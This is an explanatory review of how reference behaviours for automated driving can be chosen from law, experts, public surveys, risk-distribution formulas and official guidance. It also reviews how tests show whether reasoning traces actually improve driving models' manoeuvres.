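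The researchers invited 35 people and interviewed 18 of them, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, in fields from motion planning to law. The interviews began with open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions, local custom, courtesy towards other road users and adequate warning before a human has to take over.

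A single category, such as legal compliance, can matter at several levels. Some experts treated it as a moral baseline. Another took it to mean driving so predictably that others recognize a good driver, and a third wanted the car to log any red light it ran.

Next the experts watched a video of almost the same cyclist scene, but with the opposite lane empty. The passenger is going to an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed, but the cyclist is riding half as fast and no safe passing zone is in view.

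Only one expert, the law specialist, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six gave reasons why it should overtake. They said that a car that stays behind a cyclist can make her nervous, and that the growing queue creates further risks. Several others predicted that the human would take the wheel and pass.

The question was what the people in the scene *would* do next, and views about what the car *should* do came up unprompted, so the six-to-one split was not a vote on the car's behaviour. The coding is also uncertain in places. The paper lists one expert among those who favoured overtaking but elsewhere describes the same person as a defender of strict rule-following.

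Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. Obeying the law is the default. The car may break the law within narrow limits if obeying it would defeat something more important, as long as safety is fully maintained.

The answer then depends on what "fully maintained" means. The experts cited safety both for staying behind, because overtaking is risky, and for passing, because a queue of frustrated drivers is risky. These 18 people also have no public mandate to decide how much danger a cyclist should accept. They are best valued for their reasons, which anyone can examine, rather than for how many of them agreed. A tester can use the 13 categories as a checklist of what a reference behaviour might have overlooked without treating the experts' preference as binding.

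### What the public accepts

People who never chose to share the road with driverless cars will bear part of the risk, which is a good reason to ask them how the cars should behave. The largest attempt to do so is the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed visitors a car that could no longer stop and asked which of two crashes should happen. The characters varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things. Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and found that answers differed widely between cultures.

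The study is impressive as research on people, but few defend it as a source of reference behaviour. American respondents tended to prefer sacrificing the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records. D'Amato and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdsourcing collects prejudice along with moral judgement. They add that no car can reliably identify such traits or foresee who will die. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, likewise call dilemma studies an insufficient basis for policy.

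A defender can reply that rules which most people find repugnant will not last, because people will refuse to ride in the cars or to tolerate them. That is true, and it makes public opinion a useful check on a reference behaviour chosen for other reasons. It doesn't turn a popular preference into a justified one. The dilemmas also leave out most of driving, since visitors could not choose to have slowed down earlier. (Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, but their answers are evidence about the models.)

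Surveys about ordinary traffic come closer to what a tester needs. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* describes one based on the agent-deed-consequence model. According to this model, people judge an act by the character or intention of the person doing it, the act itself and its outcome. A survey about the cyclist might describe a considerate or an aggressive driver who stays behind the line or crosses it, after which the cyclist rides on or falls. These options combine into eight short stories, and comparing people's ratings of them shows how much each element affects their judgment.

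In the study, 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy rated how acceptable a driver's conduct was in stories about low-stakes driving. All three elements affected their ratings. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, and deontologists, who emphasize duties and rules, weighted the elements similarly. Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, concludes that the findings generalize, but agreement among philosophers of different schools is no evidence that non-philosophers in other countries would agree. The team plans to test wider populations and other languages.

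If ratings depend on the outcome, people will condemn a manoeuvre when a cyclist happens to fall and approve the same manoeuvre when she doesn't. A reference behaviour has to be judged on the information available to the car at the time, so a survey used to choose one should not reveal the outcome.

### A fair share of the risk

Most manoeuvres harm nobody, but nearly all shift small risks from one person to another. A car that passes a cyclist closely saves its passenger a minute but increases the cyclist's risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) expresses this shifting of risk as a formula that a car can evaluate while driving.

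The planner generates many candidate trajectories. For each trajectory and each road user it multiplies the probability of a collision, *p*, by the estimated harm, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value over the planning period as that person's risk, *R*. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and collision angle *α*, that change is

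Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 *v*_A *v*_B cos *α*)

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts each change into harm, separately for people protected by a vehicle and people who are not.

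Any trajectory whose risk exceeds a set maximum drops out, unless no better one exists. The planner compares the rest by a total cost that includes comfort and progress as well as risk. The risk part is

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

where each *w* is a weight. *J*_B is the average risk over everyone involved, so it favours the lowest total. *J*_E is the average difference in risk between any two people, which favours equality. *J*_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J*_R gives a discount for risks that people bring on themselves, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. (As printed, *J*_R is a sum while *J*_B is an average. Unless a developer also divides *J*_R by the number of people, a large enough discount would make danger to a rule-breaker count as a benefit.)

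Invented risk figures for the cyclist, in arbitrary units, show how the first two terms can conflict. An oncoming driver may or may not be round the next bend.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average, *J*_B | Inequality, *J*_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 1 | 12 | 0 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Cross the line | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

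Crossing the line puts all three people at more risk than staying behind, but it scores best on equality because their risks are about equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down problem. The car stays behind if equality and average risk have equal weight, but crosses if equality has more than four times the weight of average risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk open. The main objection to their method is that the formula therefore moves the moral question to the choice of those values without answering it. They reply that the method at least makes the question explicit, so that a society can debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. This is a fair point, because every planner distributes risk somehow, and most do so without anyone having written down the rule.

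They tested the method with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, comparing it with a "selfish" planner that considers only its own passengers and a standard planner that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's and substantially reduced the risk to others, most of all to pedestrians and cyclists. The harm from simulated crashes largely confirmed this, but harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users could not react to the car. Later researchers have continued to ask whose risk a planner should minimize. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*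 (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, and concedes that driving ethics is hard to define objectively and therefore hard to measure.

### Official guidance

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put the protection of people above every other benefit. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any choice between victims based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting one victim against another, although they allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

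An expert group of the European Commission followed in 2020 with 20 recommendations. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the group treats the crash dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. The group wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. It also recommended that authorities consider revising traffic rules and investigate when an automated vehicle might depart from them.

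Such bodies have a mandate that no research team has, and their members come from law, philosophy and engineering. But their texts settle little. "Protect people first", for example, does not determine whether a car should pass a cyclist. A regulator could reply that general principles are meant to rule out the worst options and leave the details to standards and tests. The ban on using personal features, at least, does rule out something definite.

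The German ban on choosing by age concerns whom to hit once a crash is unavoidable. It does not rule out slowing down more for a child on the pavement than for an adult, as a good driver does. The driver is predicting that the child is more likely to run out, and slowing down puts nobody else at risk. Geisslinger and colleagues go further than the rule requires and leave age out of their harm model, though they still distinguish people in vehicles from people on foot or on bicycles. Their planner therefore assigns the same harm to a blow whether it hits a student or an eighty-year-old. This treats people equally in one sense, but it may give frail people less protection.

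### The cyclist under all five

| Source | Stay behind | Cross the line with wide clearance | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and duty of care | Yes, where the ban is explicit | Only to avoid a collision, or under a legal exception | The wording of the local rule |
| Experts' reasons | Acceptable, but with costs | Favoured by most who gave a preference | Whether the car can see enough road |
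| Public judgement | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | How a survey describes the scene |
| Fair distribution of risk | Yes, with equal weights and the invented numbers above | Only with other weights, and below the maximum risk | The weights and the maximum |
| Official guidance | Compatible | Left to lawmakers | Whether an authority has made an exception |

The clearest disagreement is between the law and the experts, over what counts as an "obstruction". Some traffic codes let drivers cross into the opposing lane to get round one. D'Amato and colleagues apply this rule to a double-parked vehicle, but it is doubtful that it covers a moving cyclist, who has as much right to the lane as the car. One of the experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues pointed out that British drivers may overtake a cyclist who is travelling below 10 miles an hour. The same manoeuvre can be lawful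 in one country and an offence in another, even though the danger to the cyclist is the same.

Geisslinger and colleagues use nearly the same scene to illustrate their maximum acceptable risk. In their drawing, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the maximum, so the car stays behind. The experts mostly saw little danger in an empty lane. Much of this difference may be about facts, since a planner that allows for a vehicle beyond its view will rate the same empty lane as riskier.

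Squeezing past the cyclist within the lane breaches the duty of care, leaves the cyclist less room than the experts wanted, concentrates the risk on the most exposed person, and conflicts with the European demand for equal protection. Nobody has surveyed the public about this manoeuvre, but a tester can fail a car for it without first deciding which source has the most authority.

The dispute also shrinks in an emergency. If the cyclist hits a pothole and falls too close for the car to stop, and the oncoming lane is clear, the law, the experts and the risk formula all favour crossing the line. The five sources differ most when nobody's life is in immediate danger and the car could follow the cyclist for another two minutes.

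### A set of acceptable manoeuvres

If careful people can defend both staying behind and crossing, a test that accepts only one will fail cars for a defensible choice and reward developers for guessing the tester's preference. A better reference lists what the car may do, what it must not do, and the conditions that move a manoeuvre from one list to the other.

For the cyclist, the reference might list two acceptable actions. The car could follow at a gap of at least two seconds or, where local law has an exception, cross the line if it leaves 1.5 metres of clearance and can see far enough ahead. A car at 10 metres per second gains 5 metres each second on a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, so it takes four seconds to get from 10 metres behind her to 10 metres in front. In that time the car covers 40 metres, and an oncoming vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour covers another 56. The car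 therefore needs to see about 96 metres of empty road, plus a margin. If a bend 50 metres ahead blocks the view, crossing is unacceptable under all five sources.

The set of acceptable behaviours must be narrow enough that some responses fail. If the reference accepts "any cautious behaviour", a car that stops dead behind the cyclist passes. The reference should also account for how long the car follows the cyclist. Following for 30 seconds is plainly fine, but following for ten minutes with 20 cars behind may not be, and the reference could then require the car to pull over where it can to let them pass.

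### When the judges disagree

Several judges usually draw up these sets of acceptable manoeuvres by discussing each case until they agree. This produces tidy labels but loses information about how their judgements differed. It is better for each judge to write down independently, before any discussion, which manoeuvres they consider acceptable, why, and what they assumed about the scene.

Many disagreements between judges disappear once their assumptions are stated. Some of Suryana and colleagues' experts assumed that a human could grab the wheel, and others had different traffic laws in mind. A tester can settle such differences by stating the facts more fully and asking again. If judges still disagree when given the same facts, they disagree about values, and the tester should record that disagreement. For example, an entry might show that of 20 judges, 18 accept staying behind, 11 accept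 crossing and none accepts squeezing past. The tester can then fail every car that squeezes past and report separately how often cars chose to cross, the manoeuvre that divided the judges.

Raw agreement can flatter the judges, so testers should correct it for chance. Suppose two people each accept 80 of 100 manoeuvres and give the same verdict on 84. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the agreement found with that baseline:

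*κ* = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

The judges achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance, which is a good deal less reassuring than 84%.

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), graders applied a rulebook to 200 collision scenarios. Wherever the graders disagreed, the team revised the rules and the scenarios until the answers matched, but it kept no agreement statistics. Readers therefore cannot tell how contested the original cases were, and the revisions may have removed the scenarios with the most moral content.

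### Giving the norms to the model

Once a developer has settled on norms, the simplest way to get them into the car is to write them in the prompt, the text instructions that a language model receives along with the camera images. A prompt works well for a few general priorities, such as "never endanger a third person to resolve a conflict". Anyone can read it, and changing it takes a minute. It works less well for detailed law, because every extra sentence adds computing time and most rules are irrelevant to any one scene.

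In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the rules in a library and retrieve only those relevant to the scene. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes a search query. The system searches state laws, city ordinances, driving manuals and court cases for similar passages, then narrows them down to the five closest sentences. A language model sorts these into binding rules and safety advice, and checks each possible action for legality and safety. The system outputs every action that passes both checks, which suits a reference made up of several acceptable manoeuvres.

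In an example from the first version of *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a retrieved rule reversed a model's judgment about whether overtaking at an intersection in Boston was legal. Without the rule, the model called the action legal but unsafe. When given the city's ban on overtaking there, it called the action both unsafe and illegal.

The 2026 paper tests the method on 500 scenarios from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, 360 of them written descriptions and 140 real scenes. On the hard written cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged legality correctly 86% of the time unaided and 95% with the retrieved rules. The full system, which adds a structured chain of reasoning and worked examples, reached 99%, so most of the gain came from the retrieved rules. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate on local law without retrieval.

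Real scenes were harder, with legal accuracy between 91% and 95%. Some errors began with the camera input, where the system mistook solid lane markings for broken ones. Behind the cyclist, that mistake would lead it to apply the rule for broken markings on a road with solid ones. The system also took one to two seconds per decision, and in the road trial a human drove while it ran in parallel.

A more basic limit is that the system discards any action that breaks a binding rule. If a pedestrian steps out and the car can save her only by crossing the double line, that action fails the legal check unless the search also finds the necessity defence. The developer still has to specify, perhaps in the prompt, which of the library's rules takes priority.

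*KnowVal*, a driving system presented in 2026, retrieves ethical norms and principles of defensive driving alongside traffic law. Bi and colleagues distilled ten principles, such as benevolence and propriety, from 131 Confucian classics and attached them to 135 example situations. Their system finds the examples whose traffic most resembles the current scene. In a motorway simulator, it completed 72% to 93% of its 30-decision runs without a collision, depending on the traffic. It beat the best alternative by 8 to 25 percentage points, with some loss of efficiency. Because a run needed only to avoid a crash to succeed, the result is evidence that the system drives cautiously, but not that it acts benevolently.

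The remaining option is to build the norms into the training reward, the score that a model learns to maximize. Mbrice and colleagues tried this with a small network, not a language model, that chose whether to keep its course, swerve left or swerve right when braking could no longer prevent a crash. Under their utilitarian rules, the correct choice was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. In one version, 70% of the reward came from a model of human preferences, trained on people's choices between pairs of manoeuvres. In the other, the reward came directly from the simulated environment.

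The network chose correctly in 42.5% of the test scenarios when the reward included human preferences, and its accuracy peaked at 90.3% without them. The difference is large, but the figures are only loosely comparable, because 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve and doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 40 test scenarios.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the human raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference. Their results suggest a more mundane explanation. The network never swerved left, although left was correct in half of all scenarios, and no moral preference would explain that. In a caption, they attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the reward model had learned the noise in its data, which came from just two students. With so few raters, it is impossible to tell whether the network's behavior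 reflects a shared human intuition, the two students' habits, or a fault in training.

A norm learned through reward adds no delay on the road, which matters because a car cannot wait two seconds for an answer. But it gives developers no text to inspect. When a city changes its rule on passing cyclists, a developer who keeps the rules in a library can replace a document, while one who relied on reward has to retrain the model and then test whether it still follows the old rule.

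## Testing whether reasoning improves driving in rare situations

Testers can use a set of situations, each with a reference behaviour, to find out whether reasoning helps a car choose better manoeuvres. Reasoning could help in two ways. Training a model on written reasons may improve its driving even if it never writes any on the road. Having the model write a reasoning trace each time it plans may also improve the plan, but unlike training, this adds a delay in the car.

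A clean test would train two otherwise identical models, with and without written reasons in the training data, and then run the reason-trained model both with and without writing out its reasoning. Most published comparisons change the training and the writing together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

### How Alpamayo learns to reason

NVIDIA fine-tuned its Alpamayo model on 700,000 video segments, each with a trace that links a driving decision to its causes. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators first find the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car starts to brake or steer. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark whatever might matter, such as a cyclist ahead. Then they watch the next six seconds, pick the decision the driver made, and write a trace that cites only what they had already marked. This keeps them from explaining a manoeuvre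 by something that had not happened yet.

People write or check roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest following the same steps. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade 2,000 samples with true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time. Reasoning traces written following these steps scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form traces. Because GPT-5 helped write the labels it graded, its agreement with human graders is more reassuring than the higher scores.

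Annotators discard clips that contain illegal or unsafe driving. This is sensible for most purposes, but it matters for morally loaded situations because it may also remove justified exceptions, such as a driver crossing a double line to give a cyclist room. The model would then have few examples of such exceptions.

Imitating these traces teaches the model what a reason looks like. It doesn't guarantee that the reason fits the scene or the path, so NVIDIA adds reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several attempts at the same scene and training makes the better ones more likely. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ and the group's average is *r̄*, its weight in training is

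*w*ᵢ = exp(*β*(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)) / Σⱼ exp(*β*(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*))

where *β* sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. With *β* = 1 and three attempts that earn 5, 4 and 3, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A further term stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier self.

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model compares the trace with the reference trace and gives it 0 to 5 points. A simple program checks whether the path does what the trace states, and gives 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. The last part penalizes collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded driver's path. NVIDIA added the parts one after another to a small model:

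| Training | Average error of the likeliest plan | Trace quality (0–5) | Trace–path consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With trace-quality reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With consistency reward as well | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging a driving model by its explanations. Rewarding only good traces made the traces much better, but the paths matched them less often and strayed slightly further from the recorded driver's. The gains in trace quality and consistency also count for somewhat less, because the training rewarded those same measures. The drop in average error from 2.12 to 1.92 metres is better evidence, since neither of the two rewards in use at that point measured it directly.

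### What Alpamayo's results can and cannot separate

NVIDIA first compared models trained with and without reasoning traces in an open-loop test, where a model plans from a recording and its decisions don't affect what happens next. NVIDIA measured the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over about six seconds, using the best of six plans. On difficult scenes, the model trained only on trajectories was off by 0.994 metres and the one trained with reasoning traces by 0.868 metres, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. On the ordinary test set, the improvement was 4.8%.

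An intermediate version, which learned short action labels such as "gentle decelerate" without reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres on the difficult scenes. So only about half of the improvement came from having the model explain its action, and the rest came from having it name the action. The best-of-six measure is also generous, because a car can drive only one plan.

In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan and then has to deal with the result. NVIDIA ran 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives in three dimensions. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, with margins of 3 and 2 percentage points. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. This drop, which NVIDIA describes as a 25% reduction, amounts to less than one scene in 75, and the margins were again 2 to 3 points. The distance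 driven between events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but it barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres, when NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault.

These results suggest that the reasoning model is better at staying on the road. They provide little evidence about how it drives around other people, partly because the other road users in AlpaSim follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

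These results also don't show whether the better model's advantage came from training on reasoning traces or from writing them while driving. Writing 40 reasoning tokens took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan, so it would be useful to know whether this step improved the driving.

NVIDIA has since released newer versions of Alpamayo. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 as the same architecture as R1, with reinforcement learning added to align reasoning traces with actions. The R1 paper already describes such a stage, so the publicly downloadable R1 model had probably not been through it. Outside researchers have tested both Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, and those tests come closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of writing out the reasoning.

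### Training on reasons, with the writing switched off

The best-controlled comparison so far comes from nuReasoning, the dataset of unusual driving clips that Huang and colleagues selected with Google's Gemini. They score a five-second plan from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × *C* × *A* × (0.5 *H* + 0.3 *P* + 0.2 *S*)

*C*, for collisions, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and is at fault, and 1 otherwise. *A*, for the drivable area, is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it doesn't. Because *C* and *A* multiply the rest of the score, a plan that runs someone over scores 0, however smooth or fast it is. *P* measures progress along the route, and *S* measures smoothness.

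*H*, "human-likeness", has the most weight. It depends on the distance *d*, in metres, between where the plan ends and where the recorded driver was after five seconds. Up to 1 metre it is 1, from 8 metres it is 0, and in between

*H* = 1 − *u*²(3 − 2*u*), with *u* = (*d* − 1) / 7

Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist, and the recorded driver follows her at 5 metres per second, covering 25 metres. A model that checks the road ahead and passes with plenty of room will end up far more than 8 metres further on. It loses all its points for human-likeness and scores 50 at most, even though many careful judges would accept the manoeuvre. Now suppose the recorded driver passes with two metres of clearance and the model passes with half a metre, ending 1.5 metres to one side of the recorded position. Its human-likeness is 0.985 and its score can reach 99.3. The score therefore barely reflects the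 difference in clearance, which matters most to the cyclist.

It is adequate, though, for comparing two versions of one model on the same clips. Huang and colleagues trained a small vision-language-action model, nuVLA, several times, keeping the architecture, clips and training settings the same and changing only the accompanying text. Spatial notes gave the positions, distances and speeds of nearby objects. Decision notes gave the manoeuvre and the reason for it. Counterfactual notes labelled alternative manoeuvres as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. During testing, no version generated any text before planning.

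Without notes the model scored 64.98, and with all three kinds it scored 73.09. Huang and colleagues then repeated the training with three random starting points, which gave these averages:

| Notes used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.52 |
| Spatial | 70.18 |
| Decision | 71.51 |
| Spatial and decision | 71.19 |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.33 |
| All three | 72.86 |

Repeat runs of the same version typically varied by less than half a point, so random variation between runs doesn't explain a gain of more than eight points. The gain also held under different weights in the formula, and it didn't come from human-likeness alone. The share of plans that left the drivable surface also fell, from 8.3% to 3.9%.

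It is less clear that the reasons in the notes caused the improvement. Spatial notes alone brought two thirds of the gain, though they contain only measurements, such as a van's distance and speed, and no reasons for any action. Decision notes alone brought slightly more, and adding spatial notes to them brought nothing further. The model may benefit from any text that makes it attend to the relevant parts of the scene. Training a version on decision notes shuffled between clips would help to settle this, because the text would still be fluent but the reasons would no longer fit.

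The experiment also provides little evidence about unseen situations, because the test and training clips came from the same fleet in the same few US cities. On NAVSIM, another driving benchmark with its own scale, the fully trained model scored 72.73, compared with 81.95 for a model trained on NAVSIM. Huang and colleagues give no NAVSIM result for the version without notes, so it is unclear whether the notes also helped there.

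A separate comparison tested the effect of writing out reasoning while driving. Both versions of the model were trained on the same kind of decision notes. One planned directly from the images and instructions. The other first wrote out its decision and the reason for it, and its trajectory decoder could use that text. The version that wrote first scored 70.23 and took 1,712 milliseconds per plan, while the version that planned directly scored 70.91 and took 202 milliseconds.

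Repeat runs vary too much for a difference of 0.68 points to show that writing out the reasoning did harm. But there is no sign of a benefit either, and the extra second and a half would matter a great deal on the road. The test compared two separately trained designs rather than one model with and without written reasoning, so the result might change with a larger model or a better way of feeding the text to the decoder.

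### The KITScenes comparison of planners

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests the same model with and without its reasoning trace. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-western Germany, with roadworks, accidents, closures, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 kilometres an hour. The held-out test set contains 400 of these scenes.

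Their multi-maneuver score runs from 0 to 10 and tries to avoid treating one recorded path as the only right answer. Each scene comes with three reference paths, which belong to these categories:

| Reference path | Points |
|---|---|
| Like the expert driver's | 10 |
| Right manoeuvre, wrong speed | 7 |
| Reasonable, but ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 |

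The scorer finds the reference path most similar to the model's plan and computes a similarity *s* between 0 and 1. *s* is 1 if the plan stays within a tolerance that grows with speed, and it falls to 0 at twice that tolerance. For the upper three categories, the score is *s* times the path's points, so a plan that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed path gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan loses up to two points if it is much jerkier or more winding than the reference. A plan that resembles a crash or off-road path with *s* of at least 0.4 gets that path's full points. A plan that contradicts the car's current motion gets 0.

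Any remaining plan gets 3.5 points, minus the comfort penalty, even if it resembles none of the references. This floor makes scores on the 0-to-10 scale harder to interpret. No simulation checks for collisions, so a plan that causes a collision no annotator drew can still get 3.5. A plan that just holds its speed and direction can too. Anyone who uses the score should first run this constant-velocity planner and report its result alongside the others.

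Wagner and colleagues tested seven driving models on these scenes without any further training:

| Model | Writes or uses reasoning | Average score | Average distance from expert path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 17.67 m |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.90 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.04 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.12 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.70 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.30 m |
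| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.51 m |

They conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. This is true of the best ones, but AutoVLA, which also reasons, scores below the non-reasoning models UniAD and DMAD and strays further from the expert's path than any other model in the table. Even Alpamayo 2 has a median score of 3.5, the score for a smooth plan that matches nothing.

The models also differ in much more than reasoning. NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving to train and test the first Alpamayo, recorded in 25 countries across the United States and the European Union. Planners like UniAD come from research that has relied heavily on nuScenes, a public dataset with under six hours of driving in Boston and Singapore, at speeds up to about 60 kilometres an hour. Driving on a German motorway at night differs much more from the nuScenes data than from NVIDIA's. Alpamayo might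 therefore have performed better even if it had never learned to write out its reasons.

Wagner and colleagues' follow-up supports this suspicion. They left each reasoning model unchanged but either hid its reasoning trace from the trajectory decoder or cut the trace short.

| Model | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
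| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Three of the four models did slightly better without the reasoning text, and most of the changes are about as small as the variation between runs. Alpamayo's lead therefore doesn't come from the text it writes while driving. That text often disagrees with the path, which needs separate testing. The result fits the nuReasoning finding and is stronger in one respect, because here the same trained model ran with and without the text. It doesn't show whether training on the reasoning traces made Alpamayo better.

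Results from general-purpose models give some support to the idea that broad knowledge carries over to driving. Given a single front-camera image, the car's past path and an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18, both higher than the three planners that don't reason. It is hard to say how much of these scores comes from knowledge and how much from the floor of 3.5, particularly because the scorer substitutes a constant-speed path whenever a model's output is unusable.

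Wagner and colleagues also compared their score with closed-loop results, using one model in a simulator. The correlation was 0.59, which means that the score accounts for about a third of the variation in closed-loop performance. Plain distance from the expert path had a weaker correlation of −0.45 (negative because a larger distance is worse). The score is reasonable for screening models but poor for choosing between two that are close.

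### When the model misjudges what is there

A model that misjudges distances can reason soundly and still choose a bad manoeuvre. Testers who see only the manoeuvre may blame the model's reasoning when its perception failed, so they need to test perception separately.

Huang and colleagues asked several vision-language models more than 16,000 questions about the nuReasoning test clips. Models that had not been trained on the dataset did fairly well on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, correctly answered 69% of those about layout. But when the answer was a position, these models all got less than 3% right. A correct answer had to be within 1 metre on the road, or within 8 units in an image 1,000 units wide.

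Gemini did only slightly better on distance and motion. Its distance estimates were correct 14% of the time, with a tolerance of 1 metre plus 5%, so any answer from 18 to 22 metres counted as correct for a van 20 metres away. It judged speed correctly in 16% of cases and the time until a possible conflict in 6%.

Training on the dataset helped a lot with distance and much less with motion. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, judged distance correctly in 75% of cases, up from 10%, but judged speed correctly in only 32%. When it predicted another road user's path over five seconds, its average error was never within 1 metre, and was within 5 metres less than a tenth of the time.

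Misjudging the cyclist's speed can make overtaking her unsafe. If she rides at 5 metres per second, the pass takes four seconds and the car behind her needs 96 metres of empty road. At 7 metres per second, the pass takes 6.7 seconds and the car needs about 160 metres. A model that mistakes the higher speed for the lower one could pull out when it shouldn't, even if it weighs the law, her safety and the queue behind correctly.

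Some of nuReasoning's figures hint at how much a model benefits from good measurements of the scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the dataset's labels for alternative manoeuvres using object positions, map data and the recorded driver's later path, and human experts accepted 76% of those drafts. When the same model took the test without that information, it matched the final labels on whether an alternative was safe, suboptimal or unsafe only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The comparison is rough, since experts who review a draft are inclined to accept it and the tasks were not identical. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model was much better at judging manoeuvres than at perceiving the scene.

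Findings differ on how much driving-specific training improves a model's grasp of a scene. Huang and colleagues, who developed AutoMoT, found that it added little, whereas the nuReasoning team found very large gains. The two teams probably measured different things. A general model can already identify a pedestrian crossing ahead, but it is bad at estimating her distance in metres, a skill that a driving dataset can teach.

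A model may also perceive more than its text answers show. A trajectory decoder works from the network's internal state, so it doesn't need distances expressed in text. Poor answers are therefore a reason to examine the car's driving near pedestrians and cyclists more closely, but they don't prove that it will misjudge them.

### Answers that don't depend on the picture

A model can also get the right answer without examining the scene. Before any driving-specific training, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 99.6% of nuReasoning's questions about whether two paths would conflict, although it could hardly ever locate anything. It probably scored so high because most pairs of road users never come into conflict, so "no" is nearly always correct.

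*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025) presents DriveBench, which tests whether vision-language models base their answers to driving questions on what the images show. The models were given questions with clear images, degraded images and no images. They often gave plausible answers drawn from general knowledge or from the wording of the question. An answer like "slow down and watch for pedestrians" suits almost any junction, so a grader who sees only the text will rate it well even if the model missed a child at the kerb.

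A tester can easily check whether a model relies on the image by running every question a second time with a blank image and a third time with an image from another scene. Only the part of the score that the model loses in these runs is evidence that it used the original image.

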